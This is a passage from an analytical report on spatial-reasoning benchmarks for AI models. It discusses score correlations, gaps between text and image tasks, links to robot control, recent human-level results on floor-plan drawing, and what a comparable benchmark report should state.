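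Several benchmarks found positive correlations between scores on different kinds of tasks. *CityCube* (2026) tested 25 models on 59 tasks about city scenes and found substantial correlations between its five task groups. In *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), correlations between ten kinds of visual reasoning ranged from 0.44 to 0.97, but three-dimensional spatial reasoning was among the kinds least related to the rest. *SpatialTree* (2025) found weak correlations between basic spatial skills and stronger ones between complex tasks such as route planning.

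A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same spatial ability. Across the 13 models in *ORIGAMISPACE*, naming and layering scores correlate at about 0.95. Most of the models were weak at both, and the two strongest led on both, so general ability could explain the result. For example, if two tests each correlated at 0.8 with general ability and at 0.64 with each other, general ability would account for the whole relationship, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Among models of equal general ability, a high score on one test wouldn't help predict the score on the other.

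Low correlations can also mislead. *GamiBench*'s scores on simple and complex patterns correlate at only about 0.60, or 0.39 without GPT-5, although both groups use the same task and prompt. Each group has so few patterns that chance would limit the correlation to roughly 0.7 even if both groups measured exactly the same ability.

Rim and colleagues analyzed individual questions instead of total scores and concluded that their rotation and object-counting tasks measure largely separate skills. But for four of the models, success on a rotation question was linked at least as closely to success at counting the hidden objects in the same scene as to success on the other rotation question about that scene. This may be because the rotation task also involves counting hidden objects.

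A model's scores can differ widely between tests. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that one fine-tuned version of the NVILA model scored 93.8% on a depth test and 62.9% on a test of spatial relations. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* uses 80 text questions. The table lists the leading models on that test, tested in 2026, with their floor-plan scores, where 0 is the level of random plans and 1 is perfect.

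| Model | Text questions (%) | Floor plans from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 90.0 | 0.039 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 | 0.386 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.8 | 0.336 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.5 | 0.145 |

The best and worst of these models differ by only five questions on the text test, so their ranking on it means little. On floor plans, their scores range from no better than random to more than a third of the way to a perfect score. Evidently, a model can reason well about a space described in text and still fail to work out a layout from pictures. Similarly, a model's folding score from text instructions may be a poor guide to how well it reads a crease pattern.

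### Whether scores predict success with real objects

Benchmark papers often mention robotics as a reason to test spatial reasoning. *VLM4VLA* (2026) tested the connection by turning vision-language models into robot controllers with a few added parameters. Starting from a vision-language model worked better than training a controller from scratch, but a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it controlled the robot. Improving a model at specific skills related to physical action didn't reliably improve control either.

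Tests that closely resemble a physical task may better predict performance on it. *HEIR* (2026) ranked three robot-control models by how accurately they predicted recorded movements, then ran each on a real robot for 60 trials of picking up and placing objects. The success rates of 68%, 60% and 37% followed the same order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ranking would match that order one time in six, and the top two models differed by only five successful trials.

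Neither study involved physically folding paper. To do that, a robot also has to grip a thin sheet, line up its edges and press the crease, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure these skills.

### Newer models and a gap that closed

Late-2026 results on related spatial skills show how quickly older scores can go out of date. Gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra identified assembly mistakes in photographs of IKEA furniture about 80% of the time. The best model in November 2025 scored 28%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% to 39.4% for the other models with a score.

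Blueprint-Bench 2 has a human score for comparison. In this test, an AI model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws a floor plan showing the rooms and doorways. GPT-5.5, which scores 0.362, was among the leaders when Andon Labs released the test in May 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 0.586, the same as the human score. The record has risen by about 0.04 a month.

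The tie between people and Gemini 4 Carbon is less certain than it looks, because people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments. If those 12 were easier or harder than the rest, people would have scored differently on the full set. The models also kept notes from one apartment to the next, so they could learn from all 50. Scoring Gemini 4 Carbon on the same 12 apartments would give a fairer comparison.

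The test also measures a different skill from folding or mental rotation. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. If the real apartment has six doorways and a model draws six, four of them correctly, the two plans have eight different doorways between them, so the model scores 4/8 on this part before adjustment for guessing. The scoring ignores rotations and reflections, so a mirror image of the right plan gets full marks, whereas in a mental rotation test it is usually the wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's result shows that a large spatial gap can close within months, but not that the gap in folding has closed.

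GPT-6 Astra has closed the human lead in spatial reasoning on some tests but not others. OpenAI's head of applied research, Boris Power, made the broader claim in September 2026 that Astra had closed the lead in spatial reasoning, according to IT之家's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026), a Chinese news report. Astra beat people on *FlowBench*'s questions about relations between objects, but its 0.497 on floor plans is below the human score, and Astra Pro was far behind people at finding the changed view of a room. One question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) is whether two more books would fit on a library shelf with visible gaps. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on each of three attempts.

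### What a comparable report should state

- The exact model and version, the date of the test, and the reasoning setting.
- The full prompt, how the options were ordered, and how unreadable replies were counted.
- Any tools the model could use, such as code, image editing or a folding simulator.
- The number of questions in each group, how the groups were weighted, the chance level and the margin of error.
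- Where the questions came from, and whether they were public before the model was trained.
- How many people took the test, who they were, and whether they answered the same questions as the models.
- The model's answer to every question, so that others can compare models directly.
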